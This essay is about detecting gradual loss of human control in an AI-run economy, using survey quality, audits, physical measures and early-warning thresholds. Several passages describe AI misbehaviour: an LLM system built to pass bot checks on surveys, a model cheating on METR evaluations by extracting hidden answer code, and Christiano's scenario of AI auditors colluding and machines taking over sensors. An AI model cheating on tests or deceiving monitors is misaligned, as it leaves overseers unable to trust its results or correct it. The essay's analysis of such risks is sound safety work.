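AI can be involved at each step of producing official figures. Accounting and payroll software prepares many company returns and tax filings, and its makers are adding AI to it. People can ask a chatbot to answer a survey for them. Statistical offices also use AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used machine learning since 2014 to classify written descriptions of workplace injuries. Using AI doesn't necessarily make the figures worse, and BLS found its software more accurate on average than its human coders.

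A bigger problem arises if sources that look separate all depend on the same firm. An employer's survey return and its insurance records both come from its payroll system. If an AI-run firm invented employees, it could report the same false number in both, and the annual correction would confirm the error. Of these sources, only the household survey does not rely on the firm. No such source exists for machines that AI-run firms sell to one another, because no household sees the sale.

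### Fewer people answer

Surveys that bypass firms have become harder to carry out, and employers are answering less often as well.

| Survey | Earlier response rate | Later response rate |
|---|---|---|
| US households | 87% (October 2015) | 69% (September 2025) |
| US employers | 62% (October 2015) | 42% (September 2025) |
| UK households | 39% (2019) | 13% (2023), then 25% (early 2026) |

The American figures come from GAO, and Brookings reports that the household response rate fell further, to 64%, in November 2025. City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* reports the British fall from 39% to 13%. *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable* (Thomas, 2026) gives a slightly higher low of 14.6%, down from 47.6% in 2013. The latest British figure, 25.1%, comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and excludes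 households whose answers the ONS filled in.

When fewer households respond, chance has more effect on the estimates. If BLS approaches the same number of households and the response rate drops from 87% to 69%, the margin of error grows by about 12%. For this reason, BLS relaxed its precision requirement in April 2025, raising the change in the unemployment rate that its survey must be able to detect as statistically significant from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The loss of precision matters to a trader who reacts to one month's figures, but much less to someone looking for drift over ten years.

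Bias is more serious for long-run comparisons. It arises when people who answer differ from people who don't:

bias = share not answering × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

Suppose 4% of the people who answer a survey are unemployed, compared with 5% of those who don't. (The numbers here and in later examples are invented.) The survey understates unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points if 69% of people respond, and by 0.75 points if 25% do. Approaching more households doesn't help if the same kinds of people refuse. The response rate alone isn't enough to work out the size of this error, and BLS cautions that response rates are not closely related to bias. The studies GAO reviewed found little bias in the American unemployment rate, but none covered the years after 2021.

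In Britain, the damage was bad enough that ONS suspended publications based on the survey between October 2023 and February 2024, and they lost their status as accredited official statistics. ONS then paid respondents more, hired interviewers and enlarged the sample. By early 2026 it had about 80,000 responses a quarter, up from about 44,000 at the low point.

Those totals include people whose previous answers ONS carried forward because it could not reach them. A staffing error in May 2026 added about 4,000 such cases, which ONS estimated had a minimal effect on the headline rates. But carrying answers forward assumes that people's circumstances have not changed since their last interview, so heavy use of it could hide a sudden loss of jobs.

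Independent surveys also need a functioning government to run them. Miller and Pitts (2026) report in *More than Missing Data* that the 2025 US government shutdown led to the cancellation of October's household survey release.

Some experts suggested to GAO that administrative data, such as unemployment insurance records, could help make up for missing answers. This is sensible while firms' records are reliable, but in an AI-run economy it could replace evidence from households with more evidence from the firms.

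### AI systems that answer surveys

AI can also complete online surveys on its own. Westwood (2025) describes one such system in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. A program reads each page and converts any pictures or video into text. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in most of the tests, receives an invented identity with an age, education, income and home state, and chooses answers that fit that identity and its earlier answers. The program then moves the mouse, waits about as long as a person would need to read the question, and types with occasional mistakes.

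Westwood ran the system 300 times on 20 questions designed to catch bots and careless people. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. The checks were automated, and Westwood did not ask people to judge whether the answers looked human. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of pi, the system always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. It was less convincing on state capitals, because it got about 75% right and Westwood considered that unrealistically high.

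A few such answers could change a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls, with about 1,600 respondents on average, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to put the other candidate ahead.

Hiding a large fall in wellbeing would take many more fake respondents. In Egypt, Gallup recorded a fall from 29% to 11% in the share of people who were thriving. To hide that fall in a survey of 1,000 real people, someone would have to add about 250 fake respondents who all claimed to be thriving, or a fifth of the enlarged sample. Gallup also interviews people mainly by phone or in person. Westwood thinks surveys that draw their samples from lists of addresses are likely to be immune to fake respondents, because outsiders cannot volunteer to take part.

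That protection may weaken as official surveys move online. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to add an online option to the American household survey in 2027. Only selected households could use it, but they could let an AI assistant fill in the form. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That suggests some used AI, though people also paste text for other reasons.

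Researchers disagree about how often AI systems now answer surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), 2.4% of people tested in person failed at least one of the five most effective tests for AI agents. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% for a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some failures may have come from people who looked up or pasted answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check Prolific's detection tool.

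Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. Two of them have worked for or advised the survey platform Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Still, the low failure rates on some platforms support their point that the danger depends heavily on how a survey recruits people.

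Zhang and colleagues also found that suspect answers could shift a measure of opinion. When they asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 in the Mechanical Turk sample and 0.86 among people interviewed in person. Removing the flagged answers lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22.

Zhang and colleagues invited outside experts to build AI systems that could complete surveys without being detected. The tests caught every system whose designer did not know the tests in advance. One designer who had full details built a system that passed the four tests it attempted, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that using such a system would not be worthwhile for someone who wanted the payment. It would be cheap for a government or company that wanted a particular result, since 50 completed surveys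 would cost about $310, but its fake accounts would still have to get into the sample.

### When the tested system distorts the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model kept cheating. METR gives models software tasks and compares their results with the time skilled people need for them. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

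METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
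|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, four fail and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last is above the 50% mark. Leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

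METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. A statistical office would face the same choice if it found signs of manipulation in AI-run firms' returns. It could reject those returns, estimate the total without them, or accept them. Publishing all three results would at least show how much the total depended on that choice.

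None of the three methods deals with cheating that nobody detects. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught misconduct and that OpenAI had reported it. But METR would worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to hide it. Similarly, if auditors found fewer false returns each year, the firms might have become more honest, or their software might have become better at deceiving auditors.

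METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Monitoring that people no longer understand

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines what might happen if people kept improving their checks. Developers train AI systems to produce results that people will judge good. At first, some systems cheat, as when a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter without the revenue to match.

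People respond sensibly by penalising systems when a later investigation uncovers fraud, auditing the auditors, and installing many more cameras so that tampering with one would show up on others. Unlike the auditors in Critch's story, who lose the paper trail, they have more records than ever. The systems learn that a favourable report doesn't help them if someone later discovers it was false, and the checks work for years.

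In one scenario, automated factories increasingly make parts for other automated factories, and people can no longer follow what the machines are for. AI systems also build and maintain the sensors. Some AI auditors always report that everything is fine, while those trained to be more sceptical always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in a way people understand. Eventually, machines disable or take over the sensors and supply permanently good news, so no report records that people are dead or powerless.

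Better monitoring fails in the story because people can only train new sensors to improve on something they already know how to measure. Someone has to think of a new kind of problem and recognise that it is real, and by that point in the story humans think too slowly to do this. A country that waited until its checks began to fail might therefore be unable to design better ones.

Christiano's story differs from his forecast. He writes that in the story the technical problem is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles it more competently than he expects, and "the outcome is worse than I expect". He places the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The story also assumes about three years of rapid change, while he thinks the period could last from three to 30 years. He would find a much slower version significantly less frightening, mostly because people would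 have more time to solve the problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating resembles the early part of the story, when people can still catch the systems cheating and correct the results. It is not evidence that monitoring must eventually fail.

### Evidence from outside the firm

Collecting figures independently works best when the people who supply them have different interests. Under a value-added tax, a seller owes tax on a sale and a business buyer can usually reclaim it, so the seller gains by hiding the sale and the buyer gains by reporting it. If the same AI system kept both firms' books, their records might agree even though both were false.

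A Danish experiment published in 2011 indicates how much an outside source can help. The economist Henrik Kleven and four colleagues studied audits of about 20,000 randomly chosen taxpayers. People hid almost none of the income that employers or banks had also reported to the tax office, but they hid a substantial part of the income that no one else reported.

Random audits also let officials estimate how wrong the published total is. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI-run firms of similar size, and auditors visit 400 at random. If real output at the 400 averages 12% less than they reported, the statistical office can lower its estimate for all 10,000 by about 12%. Auditors who visited only suspicious firms would probably find more fraud per visit, but could not use the results to correct the total.

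Auditors can check a firm's figures more reliably if they can inspect something the firm cannot rewrite. In a 2007 study, the economist Benjamin Olken examined road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Engineers dug into the finished roads, estimated what the materials had cost and compared the result with what each village claimed to have spent. When officials told villages in advance that an audit was certain, rather than the usual 4% likely, missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. But the audits also led project leaders to hire more of their relatives, a form of favouritism that was harder to punish.

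AI systems may also behave differently when they expect an inspection. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Auditors would therefore do better to look for evidence from before the firm knew they were coming, such as old meter readings or the thickness of a road.

### Electricity, light, land and water

Physical quantities can expose false claims about production. Melting a tonne of scrap steel in an electric furnace takes roughly 400 kilowatt-hours. If a steelworks claims to have melted a million tonnes but its furnaces used only 200 million kilowatt-hours, it probably melted about half that amount. This check depends on an accurate meter, so an inspector should compare the meter's readings with the power station's records or measure the supply separately.

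Satellites provide a check that does not depend on local records. In a 2022 study, the economist Luis Martinez compared reported GDP with night-time light in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Higher production usually brings more lighting in streets, homes and workplaces. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstated annual growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, a country that really grew by 4% would report 5.4%. After 20 years, its economy would look about 31% larger than it was.

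Differences in what countries produce could also explain the gap, because a growing farm adds less light than a growing city. Martinez tested many such differences and the gap remained. It was also larger for parts of GDP that depend more on government data, which fits exaggeration better than a general difference in lighting. Critics of the older satellite data, including the economist John Gibson, point out that the images were blurred and could not register further increases in light in the brightest city centres. The 35% is an estimate for the most authoritarian countries as a group, so it does not prove that any particular government falsified its figures.

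Analysts would need to use this method carefully in an AI-run economy, because robots can work in the dark. The Japanese company FANUC already runs robot production lines without people for weeks at a time. If many factories worked like this, GDP could grow while light barely increased, and an analyst might mistake real growth for fraud. Electricity use and waste heat would be better measures of these factories' output.

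Even an accurate physical check could give false reassurance about a production web, whose output is real. Electricity use would rise along with GDP and confirm the boom. Sorting it by user would reveal more, as in this illustration:

| Electricity used by | Year 0 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 40 | 44 |
| Firms that mainly supply households | 50 | 56 |
| AI-run firms that mainly supply one another | 10 | 300 |
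| **Total** | **100** | **400** |

The total quadruples, but households' direct share falls from 40% to 11%. Officials could do the same for farmland and fresh water, which people eventually lose in Critch's story. Satellite images can show that a data centre has replaced a field, and a person with a weighted tape can measure the water level in a well without any company's software.

As with the input-output tables, sorting the firms would be the hardest part. An inspector can measure how much electricity and water a data centre uses, but would need the firms' own records to find out whether its calculations serve a hospital or another AI-run firm.

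## Setting a threshold and judging whether a warning would be heeded

An accurate measure is of little use as a warning until someone decides which readings should cause alarm. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mainly to predict currency and banking crises. Their method relies on past crises, but nobody has a past case of drift in an AI-run economy to study.

### Counting misses and false alarms

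An early-warning indicator is a measure with a threshold, chosen so that crossing it signals trouble in advance. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart set out a method that many later studies adopted. They chose currency crises as the event to predict and 24 months as the lead time. For each of several economic measures, they then looked for a threshold that balanced the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises.

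A common way to compare thresholds is the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = share of quiet periods with a false alarm ÷ share of pre-crisis periods with a correct alarm

An indicator that gives alarms as often in quiet times as before crises has a ratio of 1 and is useless. In an invented example, an economist has 200 yearly observations from many countries, and 20 of those observations were followed by a crisis within two years.

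| Threshold | Correct alarms (out of 20) | False alarms (out of 180) | Noise-to-signal ratio | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 90 | 0.56 | 17% |
| Middle | 14 | 18 | 0.14 | 44% |
| High | 6 | 4 | 0.07 | 60% |

The high threshold has the lowest ratio but gives no alarm in 14 of the 20 pre-crisis years. Economists therefore often require an indicator to catch a minimum share of crises, such as two thirds, and then pick the threshold with the lowest ratio among those that meet this requirement, which here is the middle one. More than half of the middle threshold's alarms are still false, because quiet years are much more common than pre-crisis years.

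The choice of threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds four correct alarms and 72 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 18 times as much harm as a false alarm. A permanent loss of human control could easily be that much worse, so a low threshold would make sense for drift. But five out of six alarms would then be false, and officials might stop listening before a correct one came.

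Edison extended this method in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

The best-known indicator of this kind compares a country's borrowing with its usual level. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how bank supervisors should calculate it and turn it into a requirement for extra capital:

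ratio = credit to households and non-financial firms ÷ GDP × 100

gap = ratio − long-term trend of the ratio

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The last formula applies to gaps between 2 and 10 percentage points. Below 2, the suggested buffer is zero, and above 10, it stays at 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A gap of 6, halfway between the thresholds, gives a buffer of 1.25%. To find the trend, supervisors fit a smooth curve to the ratio with a standard tool, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, using only data from before the date in question.

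British figures show how the calculation would have worked before the banking crisis that began in the third quarter of 2007:

| Quarter | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2004 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Q3 2004 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Q1 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| Q3 2007 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| Q1 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

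Three years before the crisis, the gap rose above the lower threshold of 2. The committee had chosen that threshold to give at least two or three years' notice, because banks get up to a year to raise the extra capital. The gap is a poor guide to when the danger has passed, since it was still growing in early 2009, partly because GDP was falling.

In the committee's figures for other countries, the average gap in the third year before a crisis was above 2 in all nine of the crises the committee classed as very severe and in seven of nine others with domestic causes. It was above 2 in only two of the six crises that spread from abroad. Germany's ratio was 11 points below its trend in the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007, largely over American mortgage securities. A country that measured only its own AI-run firms could similarly miss its dependence on firms abroad.

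False alarms are hard to count because a crisis can come years after the warning. Australia's gap averaged more than 10 points every year from 2004 to 2008, and no banking crisis followed. Spain's gap averaged 42 points in 2007. The committee's table shows no Spanish crisis, but it ends in 2009, and in 2012 Spain needed a European loan to rescue its banks. Raising the threshold in 2010 because Spain looked like a false alarm would have been a mistake.

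The committee chose its thresholds in 2010, when it already knew which countries had been in crisis, so the British example is not an independent test. However, the economists Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had shown in 2002 that the gap tended to widen before banking crises.

The same method can test headline indicators. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found in 2011 that a gap above 10 preceded 67% of crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.16. Strong GDP growth preceded 90% of crises, but its ratio was 0.60, so it also gave false alarms in more than half of quiet periods. High bank profits had an even worse ratio, 0.79. The Basel Committee notes that profits would have worked very well as a warning in the United States and Britain before 2007 but performed poorly in most other cases. The IMF official who later called those profits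 a missed warning sign was right about the two countries, but a rule based on profits would have caused many false alarms elsewhere.

### What critics found wrong with the gap

In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis use data from up to 53 countries to answer several criticisms of the gap's purpose and arithmetic. Repullo and Saurina had argued that the gap tends to grow when GDP growth slows, so supervisors would demand more capital during recessions. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis find only a weak link, a correlation of −0.08, which disappears when they leave out crises and periods when the suggested buffer is zero. They add that the buffer is meant to protect banks from credit booms, not to smooth the business cycle.

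Edge and Meisenzahl point out that the latest value of the trend can change considerably as new data arrive. However, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis show that calculating the gap with later data would have improved only the warnings given less than a year ahead, and supervisors need more notice than that.

Short records are a bigger problem for new measures. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis generated 100 artificial credit histories and calculated the gap for each one twice, leaving out the first five years the second time. Ten years later, the two results typically differed by less than half a point, but in many cases the difference was about 4 points, half the distance between the thresholds. The usual advice is to collect at least ten years of data before using the gap. A government that began measuring AI-run firms' trade with one another in 2027 would have to wait until 2037 to use such a gap to check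 for drift.

A slow change can also become part of the trend. If a ratio has risen by exactly one point a year since records began, the filter treats the whole rise as trend, so the gap is zero even after a rise of 30 points. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite the Netherlands as a real example of a long boom weakening the signal. In their data, the Dutch gap indicated trouble from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008.

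A serious drawback of defining the threshold as a departure from trend is that it could miss drift, which is slow by definition. The American labour share has been falling for about 25 years, so a trend fitted to those years would slope downwards, and a further fall at the same pace would not trigger a warning. A fixed threshold, such as a labour share of 45%, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to justify the number.

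Nobody has found an easy replacement for the credit-to-GDP gap. Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap* reports that Drehmann and James Yetman later acknowledged that the filter can create "spurious dynamics", but also found problems with the proposed solutions. Many supervisors now rely less on spotting a boom in time. According to BIS's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates*, a growing number of countries require some capital buffer even when risks are neither low nor high. A government could prepare for drift in the same way by holding takeover drills every year, whatever its indicators showed.

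### Thresholds without a past event

No country has lost control of an AI-run economy, so analysts have no record of how often a measure has correctly warned of it. Several things could partly substitute for that record.

Small failures are probably the most useful, because there could be many of them. Suppose inspectors hold surprise takeover drills at 500 AI-run firms, and staff at 100 of the firms cannot resume the work. (The numbers here and in the next illustration are invented.) A year earlier, reviewers had caught fewer than a quarter of planted mistakes at 80 of those 100 firms and at 60 of the other 400. The low catch rate gave a correct warning for 80% of the firms that failed the drill and a false alarm for 15% of those that passed, a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.19. Inspectors would then have a tested threshold for individual firms, but they still would not know how likely all the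 firms were to fail together. The rating agencies misjudged that likelihood for mortgages.

Engineers often set limits without waiting for a disaster, by working out what a structure must withstand. An analyst could do this for drift if the danger level follows from a physical need:

alarm level = danger level − yearly change × (years to publish + years to respond)

A region with ten days' stock of food is in danger once people would need more than ten days to restart supplies without AI. If officials publish the restart time after six months and training new staff takes two years, the response takes two and a half years. If the restart time grows by two days a year, it would grow by five days in that period, so the alarm level is five days (10 − 2 × 2.5). This method needs no history of crises, but it needs a danger level that people agree on. They may be able to agree on one for benefit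 and control over essential supplies. It is harder to say what share of spending households must account for to keep directing an economy.

Researchers can also simulate an economy with drift and check which measures detect it. This test can rule out measures that miss even obvious cases, but it covers only the kinds of drift its designer thought of.

Evidence from outsourcing, privatisation and disused skills is another possible substitute. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses such evidence to model how institutions lose the ability to challenge AI decisions. In the model, an institution loses up to 8% of this ability a year by delegating, plus 9% if the ability goes unused. An institution that delegates all decisions and never practises challenging them would lose half its ability in under four years.

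In Sahoo's simulations, the point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years with these rates, 8 to 12 with faster ones and 40 to 50 with slower ones. That range is too wide to set a threshold. Sahoo finds it reassuring that the endpoint is always the same, but decline is built into the main equation, which has no term that lets capacity grow, as it would when staff relearn a skill after a failed drill. Outsourcing studies may still suggest how fast skills fade, but they cannot show that the loss is irreversible.

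### Whether the figures would arrive in time

The American government publishes a first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, and the labour share usually follows a week or two later. Yearly input-output tables take about nine months. The most detailed tables take far longer, and those for 2017 came out in September 2023. European Union rules allow member countries three years for theirs.

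In the slow versions of the scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, machines replace the workers at most of the web's companies within "a few years". If that means three years, analysts would have 11 quarterly GDP figures by the end, and nearly as many for the labour share. They would have only two yearly input-output tables, and the first would cover a year when the change had barely begun. If they waited for two bad readings in a row from these tables, the alarm might come after most of the workers had gone.

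Version 1d, the fast story, leaves much less time. The table supposes that it begins on 1 January.

| American figure | Published around | What has happened in the story by then |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, first quarter | end of April | AI trading programs are using their own news sites to push companies into deals |
| GDP, second quarter | end of July | The programs have deals with almost every major company, and builders have started on well-defended facilities |
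| Input-output tables, first year | September of the second year | Factories that build more factories are spreading across the Earth |

The April figure would probably look normal, because it would cover the first 90 days, when the number of trading programs grew from none to several dozen. By July the programs would be deeply involved in the economy, so quarterly statistics would be practically useless in the fast scenario. Grid operators measure electricity use every hour, so an unexplained jump in industrial demand could appear much sooner, although someone would still have to find out what the electricity was being used for.

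### Whether anyone would raise the alarm

Some people in Critch's stories do notice, so the stories do not support the strongest version of the claim, that nobody would. In the slow versions, board members worry and some citizens ask for a shutdown. In the fast one, most people do not see how much of the economy the trading programs influence, but well-connected executives and intelligence agencies do. Some officials also worry, but they respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the programs appear to be doing good, and some religious leaders call the new wealth a miracle. The alarm fails because too few people share it, and those who do disagree about what to do.

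One historical objection to Christiano's 2019 essay is that people have often applied a new method too widely, noticed that it was solving the wrong problem, and stopped. For example, in the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician George Dantzig used his new method for finding the best solution under a set of limits to plan his diet on an early IBM computer. He told his wife to serve whatever it recommended. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. Computers have since become widespread without making people forget about things that are hard to calculate, such as love or justice.

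The objection gives good reason to doubt that people would follow a bad measure forever. Official statisticians also correct their mistakes, as Ireland's did after the absurd growth figure for 2015. But Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, and he saw at once that they were ridiculous. AI-run firms would act without waiting for approval, and households in a production web would see good, cheap food. Defenders of Christiano's scenario also point out that it concerns a world where AI does most of the economy's work, so earlier software is a weak precedent.

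Public opinion also suggests that growth does not necessarily keep people content. American GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 4% in the third quarter of 2025, yet in November the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment was close to its record low, and consumers remained gloomy in 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned.

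More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also raised the alarm in July 2026, when they signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their jobs depend on the industry, so they are harder to dismiss as people who dislike new technology.

Few of these alarms concern human control of industry, though. Consumers complained mainly of high prices and weak incomes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Other warnings follow incidents, such as AI systems breaking into computers. Someone can have all these worries without knowing whether the local power company could operate without its software. If AI-run firms later brought low prices and generous retirement packages, some of the worries would fade while dependence on the firms grew.

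Constant worry is also a poor early-warning indicator. If most people are worried in nine years out of ten, whether or not drift is happening, the noise-to-signal ratio is close to 1. A government could learn more by asking narrower questions every year, such as whether employees could do their work without AI for a week, or whether customers who complained had reached a person able to change the decision.

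### Emergencies and slow erosion

Even a specific warning has to compete for officials' time. Sahoo argues that AI systems built to hold people's attention would favour sudden, emotional events over slow changes that matter more. Under pressure to respond to the latest emergency, governments would move money and analysts away from prevention, and eventually few people would be left who could recognise or explain a slow danger. Officials would be especially likely to overlook drift, because on most days there would be nothing new to report.

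The mechanism is plausible, but Sahoo's evidence for it is weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is roughly 5% of that. The result also depends on which programmes count as prevention, and it covers only one country. The IMF's neglect of Rajan's warning is better documented, although groupthink explains it at least as well as a shortage of attention does.

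Emergencies can also draw attention to a slow problem. Like a drill, a failed harvest system or a week-long power cut might reveal that nobody knew how to take over. But if investigators then asked only how to repair the software, they could restore the supply without reducing people's dependence on it.

Sahoo also warns that official channels for objections could falsely reassure people. A government might keep a public register where anyone can challenge an AI decision, while AI systems review the challenges and reject nearly all of them. People would see that a procedure existed and assume it worked. Publishing how many challenges succeeded would help. But a low number could also mean that most decisions were sound, so people would have to re-examine a random sample to find out.

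To keep supervisors from overlooking the gap, the Basel Committee expects them to review the buffer at least every quarter, publish the gap regularly, and explain how they took it into account, even if they decide not to follow it. A similar rule for drift would require a named official to explain in public why, for example, households' share of AI-run firms' output had fallen below an agreed level. The official might still offer a harmless explanation, but other people could check it.

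A simple measure would make that easier. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite research suggesting that policymakers are likely to ignore signals they find hard to interpret. Combining several measures can predict crises more accurately, but a minister may find it harder to understand that an index has risen to 0.73 than that a region has food for ten days and needs 25 to restart its food supply.

A warning is also easier to heed if the first response is small. A credit gap of 3 points calls for a buffer of about 0.3%, so a supervisor can act on it without being sure that a crisis is coming. If the only response to a drift warning were to shut down profitable firms, officials would demand near certainty before believing it. They would more readily accept a warning that first led to an unannounced drill or an independent audit, which would also produce better evidence.

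Drehmann and Tsatsaronis point out that if supervisors respond well to the credit gap, fewer crises will follow large gaps, and the gap will seem to predict crises less well. The same could happen with warnings of drift. If officials retrained staff and rebuilt food stocks after an alarm, people would keep control of the supply, and critics could then call the alarm false and ask for a higher threshold. Before raising it, officials should check what the drills found at the time and what changed afterwards.
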